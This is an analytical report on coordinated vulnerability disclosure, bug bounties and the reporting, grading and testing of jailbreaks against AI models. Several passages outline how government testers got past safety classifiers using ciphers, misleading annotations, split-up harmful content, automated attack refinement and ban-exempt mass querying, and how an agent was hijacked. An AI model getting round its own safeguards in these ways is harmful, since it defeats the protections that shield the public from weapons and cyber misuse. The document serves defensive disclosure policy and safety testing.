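A vendor's own testers can read all of its code and test unreleased versions. Many vendors also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Other outsiders look for flaws unpaid, or as part of a job at a university or security firm. Some companies also search their rivals' products. Google's Project Zero, for example, employs full-time researchers to find flaws in widely used products, including Apple's and Microsoft's.

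The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people report software flaws and works with the vendors who have to fix them. It has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC also distinguishes the vendor from the deployer, who has to install the fix. A hospital, for example, may keep running a flawed version of a program for months after the vendor has released a fix.

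### The 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's vendor about a flaw first and publishing after an agreed time. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers can use the flaw before anyone has fixed it. If the finder waits for a fix, the vendor may never produce one, and users won't know they are at risk. A deadline is a compromise between these risks. Project Zero (2019) included one in its first message to a vendor, warning that it would publish after 90 days if no fix had appeared.

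Project Zero enforced this against large companies. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy after the team published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

Vendors met the deadline for most bugs. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 bugs so far, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the 73 reported and fixed since October 2014, the figure was 95%. The second figure overstates vendors' speed because Google published it in February, too early to include any bug that took five months to fix. But by 2020 the share had reached 97.7%, according to Security Magazine. Google credited the deadlines, but without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

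Project Zero changed its disclosure rule repeatedly. From 2020, it waited the full 90 days before publishing a flaw's details, even when a patch came early, hoping for more thorough repairs. From 2021, it allowed 90 days for the vendor to release a patch and another 30 for users to install it. In 2025, it began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the details private (Willis, 2025).

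In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, and would publish whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. She argues that attackers with AI models are more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. She also argues that they can work out what a patch repairs almost as soon as it appears, so the extra 30 days for installing the patch no longer protect users much.

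The vendors she consulted objected to cutting the deadline immediately. They said they might rush to fix bugs reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones from other people, or decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set even shorter limits for flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. But Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich calls instant exploitation an imperfect model of what attackers do, so the wait may still slow some of them down.

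### What paid outsiders contribute

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The rest came from the vendors' employees and from anyone who reported a flaw without a reward, so outsiders' total share may have been higher.

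Each programme cost about as much as one employee. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives the study's estimates as $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against around $500 for a member of a browser security team. Google's programme brought in reports of 371 flaws in released versions of Chrome, while the company's most productive internal researcher found 263. A typical employee would presumably have found fewer. The bounty figures, however, cover only the rewards, not the cost of the staff who read and checked the reports.

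Most recipients earned only one reward, and few earned enough to live on. A bounty programme therefore reaches many people whom a vendor would not hire, though Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of the most successful recipients.

Finifter and colleagues also found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, and they attributed the difference to the browsers' designs. This difference between products is not evidence that outsiders find more serious flaws than employees do.

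In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi and colleagues (2023) studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They found significant differences between the types of flaw that bounty hunters report, those that internal teams find and those that attackers exploit. Bounty hunters and internal teams therefore complement each other. Atefi and colleagues suggest that vendors use rewards to steer bounty hunters towards the types that attackers exploit.

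Browsers are unusually famous targets, and a vendor with a less interesting product may attract fewer outside researchers. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large private dataset and found support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### How AI changed the work in 2026

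By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to AI-assisted searching.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. Google's threat analysts, who count differently, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026) in The Record.

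Anthropic keeps a public record of what happens after an AI model finds a flaw. Through Project Glasswing and its own scans, the company has used Claude to search open-source software, much of which depends on small teams of maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its dashboard:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
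| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People can't keep up with either reviewing or patching. The outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers have patched about 12% of those reported to them. In May, Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

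VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares these with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. The 217 are the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the total of 629 also includes other patches that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report.

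Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that Anthropic itself has listed twice, but VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also treats the ledger's some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. More than half of the ledger's entries appeared after early September, so many maintainers had probably had less than two months to respond. The share of flaws fixed should eventually exceed 12%, though the queue is long by either count.

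Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that review. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Its maintainers have published 34 of them. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and have yet to assess nine. Curl is one mature project and may not be typical. Since late October, it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it was receiving so many.

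Experts who could find flaws used to be scarce, but now the shortage is of people who can check and fix them. Shorter deadlines add to the pressure. A large vendor can hire more engineers or use AI to write patches, but a volunteer with a full-time job may be unable to do either. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to include candidate patches where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. KIberblick's publisher, which runs a much smaller scanning project, says it checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

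### Comparing a software bug with a jailbreak

A software bug is usually easier to define than a jailbreak. Almost everyone would agree that a program is flawed if it lets a stranger log in without a password. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple test case that reproduces the flaw before Mozilla will pay a bounty. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful. Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether Amazon's technique had exposed anything that Fable should have withheld.

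Software experts also disagree about what counts. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. AI developers can still borrow the remedy of stating in advance what counts as a flaw and asking for evidence that others can reproduce. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute recommend much the same for reports of safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

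Software and AI models differ more in how their flaws are repaired. A programmer who adds a missing length check usually removes that bug for good. Atefi and colleagues found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others, which suggests that the number of easily found bugs is limited. Jailbreaks don't seem to run out like this. FAR.AI's random search found dozens for Grok 4.5 alone, and blocking one would leave the rest. Reporting a whole class of jailbreaks, with a way to test for new ones in that class, is therefore more useful than reporting another example.

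Incomplete repairs also make a fixed deadline harder to justify, because a full description published at the deadline may still help attackers find variants. The closest parallel in computing is Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor designs that vendors could not simply patch in chips already sold. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for both.

An outsider can announce a jailbreak before publishing the prompt. Project Zero does something similar with software flaws, naming the product but withholding the details. Anthropic's ledger lists a cryptographic hash for each finding, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. An academic could do the same with a jailbreak, to prove later what they had found and when.

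Updates are easier to install for a hosted chatbot than for most software. The developer changes its own servers and every user gets the new version at once, so users don't need an extra 30 days to install it. Getting updates installed is harder for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because someone who wants to misuse a model will deliberately keep the vulnerable copy, whereas a hospital that hasn't updated its systems would generally like to be safe. Updates are more useful against prompt injection, where the person running the model is the victim.

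A software flaw can affect many vendors at once, often because they use the same component. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* describes a bug in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The library's maintainers could write one patch, although each device maker still had to distribute it. Attacks on AI models can transfer between models that share no code, as many in the Gray Swan competition did. Each developer has to build its own defence, so a researcher who tells only one leaves the others exposed when the attack becomes public.

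A coordinator like CERT/CC would be at least as useful for attacks that transfer between models as it is for software flaws. The British agencies list collaboration on such attacks as a question for further research.

Outside AI researchers are at the greatest disadvantage in inspecting the product. A Project Zero researcher can download a closed program, take its machine code apart and run it one step at a time without asking the vendor. An academic can't do this with a hosted model. Atefi and colleagues found that insiders and outsiders discovered different types of flaw in browsers whose source code anyone could read. The difference is probably larger with hosted models, because outsiders see so much less of them. That makes it risky for a developer to rely on either group alone and is a good reason to give some outsiders deeper access.

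Experience in 2026 also suggests that developers should hire people to handle reports before they invite more of them. The British agencies warn that sorting reports of safeguard bypasses could take a lot of work. Outsiders can reduce that work by testing how reliably an attack works, merging near-identical cases and checking whether a proposed repair stops new variants. AI tools have made software flaws easy to find, and *Claudini*'s results with agents suggest that attacks on models are becoming easy to find too, so a careful report that a developer can act on may soon be more useful than ten new attacks.

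## Reporting a flaw in an AI model

Suppose an academic finds a prompt that gets a leading chatbot to help with biological weapons. She wants the developer to fix the flaw and eventually wants to publish. First she needs a channel that accepts reports of jailbreaks.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the relevant policies, but jailbreaks were in scope in only 27%.

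OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction in its public Safety Bug Bounty. The company pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack someone else's agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. One likely reason is that injections harm customers.

### Finding a channel

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with programmes for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. The table compares five developers in late 2026, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok.

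| Developer and subject | Where a jailbreak report goes | Who can use it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Private bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 at launch |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Public programme on HackerOne | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic: other jailbreaks | Email address | Anyone | None promised |
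| OpenAI: biological weapons | Private bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools in the product | Any user | None |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its disclosure programme | | |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | None promised |

The paid programmes cover a narrow range of flaws. Anthropic launched its bounty in 2025 to find universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that gets answers to all five of the company's biology questions from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. Conventional security flaws can still earn much more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the maximum for an exceptional one.

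Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people outside these bounties have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak to developers. This claim is slightly too strong for Anthropic. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty, but in its May 2026 policy it gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

An email address doesn't guarantee a substantive response, though. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. In a contact file valid until June 2026, xAI gave the same address for jailbreaks and offered $10,000 to $20,000 for critical flaws in its ordinary software.

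Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on feedback tools in its products instead. OpenAI took a similar view when it launched its first bounty in 2023. TechTarget reported that the bounty excluded model safety issues because they were not individual, discrete bugs.

That is a fair description of most jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Anthropic did roughly this within about two weeks of the Fable 5 recall. Even if a repair will take years, the developer still needs to know what to repair. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for illegal content. These may suit a user who has received one offensive answer, but neither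 let them describe a jailbreak method that produces hundreds, and Google did not promise to act on either kind of report.

A stronger objection to open channels is the effort of reading the reports. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) describes many poorly researched, AI-written reports and Google's freeze on its bounty for open-source software. Anthropic tries to limit such reports in its ordinary bounty by requiring a working demonstration and closing theoretical reports written by AI.

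### Signing a confidentiality agreement

Anyone who joins either paid programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. The usual embargo for a software flaw ends after about 90 days, but these agreements have no such limit. For ordinary flaws in its own products, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep them confidential until it has a fix and then agrees a publication date with them.

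Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Early publication is risky, details of a jailbreak can help attackers find variants, and the answers it produced may themselves be dangerous.

These reasons justify withholding prompts and answers, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. The main harm to the developer would be embarrassment, though there is some risk that a general description would give attackers a useful hint.

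Anthropic already accepts similar terms for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without an NDA, tell other developers about it and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the government restricted the model. The programme doesn't pay for reports, although Anthropic has warned that without well-paid channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

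The academic's choice depends largely on whether she needs to publish. A doctoral student who signs an NDA with no end date could lose a chapter of her thesis. She may do better to email the developer, propose a publication date and give up the prize. A third option is 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in many companies' models, but its *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails.

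### Grading the severity

Developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers also like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to grade leniently. A shared scale would make this harder. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

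- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the total seems to underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0.

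Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging library that let attackers run code on other people's servers. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell before the flaw becomes public. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain would have been large. The scale also allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's level if it leads to the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Assessors could therefore have rated this jailbreak critical even if the technique was narrow or unreliable.

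Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0.

Publishing a software flaw thus lowers the capability gain, whereas a jailbreak technique gets the highest discoverability score once it is public. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero. An academic who reports a jailbreak privately could therefore receive a lower severity rating than someone who posts the same one online. That is reasonable for measuring immediate danger but a poor way to set rewards, so a developer that paid by severity should leave discoverability out of the calculation.

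Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible. Before Anthropic did this, Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools. But the result depends heavily on which tools the assessor chooses. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models would put the capability gain close to zero, but a test on harder code might show a larger gain.

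A developer can easily publish a scale, but it would find accepting someone else's grade harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with approval from its leadership, and it would have to publish how often it did so. The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help the academic with a biological weapons jailbreak.

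### Legal risk and safe harbours

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have broken the developer's terms of service just by testing it. The developer could suspend her account or, in principle, sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

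Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the disclosure rules, including under US laws on computer access and copyright. The company would also waive conflicting parts of its terms of service. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts from suspension or restores them after a fair appeal. Universities and nonprofits could vet the researchers and give them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys.

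Developers have adopted only parts of this. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but it alone decides who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to the same condition in 2024 and thought that removing it was the most important part of a legal safe harbour. It is also unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, since that programme excludes them.

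Developers would give up little by offering a legal safe harbour, because they could still sue anyone who broke the rules. A technical one would take more work, since criminals would pretend to be researchers and somebody would have to check applications or appeals. If universities did the vetting, they would take on much of that work.

Neither commitment protects anyone from criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it is less clear whether that policy covers getting a chatbot to produce harmful text. Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, can be illegal to generate even for testing with the developer's permission.

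### Sending one report to several developers

An academic whose jailbreak works on several models has to repeat most of this process for each developer. Even when one finder tells every developer about a flaw, the developers may not coordinate their responses. In late July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered it a single issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last.

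Developers have some arrangements for telling one another about flaws. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for such a process, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on how much they use it.

Outsiders need a different system for reporting flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 places to report AI flaws and incidents. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three places accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers the group spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

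In 2025, members of this group proposed standard reports for AI flaws, covering both safety and security problems, and a shared system for distributing the reports. FLARE-AI, launched in July 2026, is open-source software that implements much of this proposal. The person who found the flaw fills in six required fields and can add more detail. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the software directs the finder to the authorities and does not accept the material.

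At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign CVE numbers, although OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its own CVE policy.

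Connecting to FLARE-AI should require little from a developer beyond the staff time to sort more reports. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave feedback on the design, but that doesn't commit their companies to fixing the flaws people report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed going further by creating an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting each report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem. Finders would then receive public credit and a bounty from a fund that developers would pay into. The clearing house would also publish how often people jailbroke each model and how long the fixes took.

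Paying the bounties would probably be the smallest burden on developers, who would also lose control over grading and timing. A deadline that suited a company with a large safeguards team might expose a slower one. A record that a company knew about a jailbreak could also help someone who later sued it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of such lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence, and a shortage of staff would explain xAI's silence equally well. The clearing house would need excellent security because it would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, which attackers would want to steal.

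If membership is voluntary, the companies with the weakest safeguards will have the least reason to join, because the published figures would make them look worst. For now, an academic whose jailbreak works on several models should contact all the affected developers before signing an NDA with any of them, because the first NDA might prevent her from warning the others.

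## Getting privileged access to a developer's systems

An academic with an ordinary account can find a jailbreak, but she usually can't tell which safeguards it got past or how close a failed attempt came to working. To find out, she needs the developer's help or a different model whose internals she can inspect. By 2026 there were four main routes to privileged access.

| Route | Who can use it | What it adds | Publication terms | Who can end it |
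|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits | Researchers whom the developer accepts | More queries, but no view inside the system | The developer's ordinary terms | The developer |
| Contracted testing | Organisations the developer chooses | Early versions of a model, often through an API | Set by the contract | The developer, within the contract |
| Government agreement | Government institutes | Prototypes, unprotected models, internal information | The institute may tell the developer first and withhold details | Either side |
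| Shared research facility | Researchers the facility accepts | The internal states of large open models | The researcher decides | The facility or its funder |

### Credits, contracts and shared facilities

Credits are the easiest form of access to get. Anthropic offers free use of Claude to researchers working on AI, and OpenAI has a similar programme. A doctoral student told Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, in an interview for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, that API experiments get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant. But the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data spent only about $200 on queries, so money is often not the main obstacle.

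Cybersecurity professionals can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets them use some models for legitimate work that the safeguards would otherwise restrict. The developer still chooses which models to offer. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what employees and outsiders can use may widen.

In contracted testing, a developer invites an organisation to examine a model, often before release. The nonprofit METR has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's outside evaluators work through its API, using settings, where available, that stop the company from storing their material. The contract can give the developer some control over publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and said that none of its other reports had this condition.

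Researchers can use a shared facility without involving the developer. The best known is the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It runs large open-weight models on its own hardware and lets researchers read and change their internal states remotely. This suits groups that can legally download a huge model but can't afford to run it. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had given up on the largest open models because fine-tuning them was too costly and complicated. Researchers can't use the facility to see what happens inside a closed product.

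### What Anthropic gave two government institutes

Government agreements have provided the deepest access that developers have described publicly. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first US agreements in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has voluntary arrangements with the same two companies.

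In September 2025, Anthropic described the access it had given both institutes. They received safeguard prototypes, live classifier scores, and models with protections ranging from none to the full set. They also received documentation covering the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, and the specific requests that the safeguards should block.

The scores help because most attempts on a good classifier fail. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a tester changes a prompt so that its score falls from 0.97 to 0.81. An ordinary user would see the same refusal both times, but the tester knows that the change helped. Access to an unprotected model shows testers what the model could have said without any safeguards, which they need to know because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

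The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that misleading annotations in the text, ciphers, and harmful material broken into innocent-looking pieces could get past early versions. They also built systems that improved attacks automatically, one of which turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In response to another universal jailbreak, which disguised entire harmful exchanges, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This is more ambitious than blocking a reported prompt, but Anthropic did not say what it changed or how well the new design worked against new attacks of that class.

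Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers find more sophisticated flaws. That is plausible, but the company reported no comparison with an equally skilled team that saw only the model's outputs. The institutes also had national security expertise, plenty of time and, during critical phases, daily contact with Anthropic's staff, any of which could account for part of their success.

### OpenAI's account of the partnership

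OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more detail about what happened to the reports. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and attacked it after its release in July 2025. CAISI found two conventional security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

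An expert in only one of the two fields might well have missed this attack, because a software tester could have dismissed the flaws as harmless and a specialist in prompt injection might never have looked for them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policy guidance and models without certain guardrails. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies and further training for the classifiers. Some of the flaws it found were in the product's configuration, and let harmful material enter or leave without triggering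 moderation.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak for the full system then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had disabled bans for its accounts.

### The classifier test of February 2026

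UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in February 2026 the institute's automated testing got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers for a few hundred dollars in queries. The testers saw only what an ordinary attacker would see, without scores or internal documents, and their most important privilege was permission to keep testing.

Each attack took more than 600,000 queries, on accounts that were exempt from bans. UK AISI acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a developer banned each account after 1,000 queries, an attacker would need at least 600 accounts for one attack. Opening those accounts without being noticed could easily cost more than the queries. The cost of the queries also leaves out months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help.

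The test was therefore severe for the classifiers but provides much weaker evidence about the whole product. Exempting the accounts from bans was sensible, because a developer needs to know how a classifier performs if account monitoring fails. But a claim about real misuse would need a second test with bans switched on. The institute itself recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, the kind of protection its exempt accounts avoided.

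UK AISI notified both companies before publishing, and both developed countermeasures. It also withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the method. An academic without privileged access could have notified the companies too, but would have struggled to finish the experiment on an ordinary account.

### The case against audits that use outputs alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs matter and can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. The results can also be misleading, because a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

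Besides fine-tuning the model, a researcher with white-box access can alter its internal states directly and check whether it still behaves safely. This may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text.

An auditor with internal access can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With outputs alone, she can collect examples and hope they are representative, but with internal access she can test whether the model's internal states encode the user's claim to be liberal or conservative. If nothing in those states distinguishes the two groups, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit them. A failed search doesn't prove this, because a better method might find the information.

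Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's tests. This can save weeks of work, since fine-tuning a large model requires settings that the developer has already found by trial and error. It also lets auditors concentrate on what the developer has not tested.

Casper and colleagues based their argument partly on the strength of gradient-based attacks, though they acknowledged that these are harder to use on text. Later experiments by Hofer and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues suggest that gradients matter less for language models, so an auditor who only wants to break a language model may not need its weights. Access matters more for working out why an attack succeeded, which component failed and whether a repair has removed the weakness.

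### Which research needs which access

A researcher is more likely to get access if she asks only for what her project requires. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to learn what access research requires. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as its training data.

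Papers evaluating models' behaviour mostly needed outputs. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment (making models follow people's intentions) used fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works, most often needed to read and change internal states. Robustness papers made more use of output probabilities, and used ordinary fine-tuning more than evaluation or interpretability papers did.

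The last result is weak because it rests on only seven robustness papers. The sample also probably gives too much weight to work by insiders, because it began with the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Even so, the difference between employees and academics was large. Of 37 papers from companies and other private organisations, 26 used only models that the researchers or their employer had built. Of 18 academic papers, one did so and ten relied on open models.

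Published papers can't show which projects people abandoned, but the interviews partly fill this gap. Seven researchers, all academics, said that access can determine whether a project happens. Eight complained about missing information. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, but later learned that the developer had never used it on that model.

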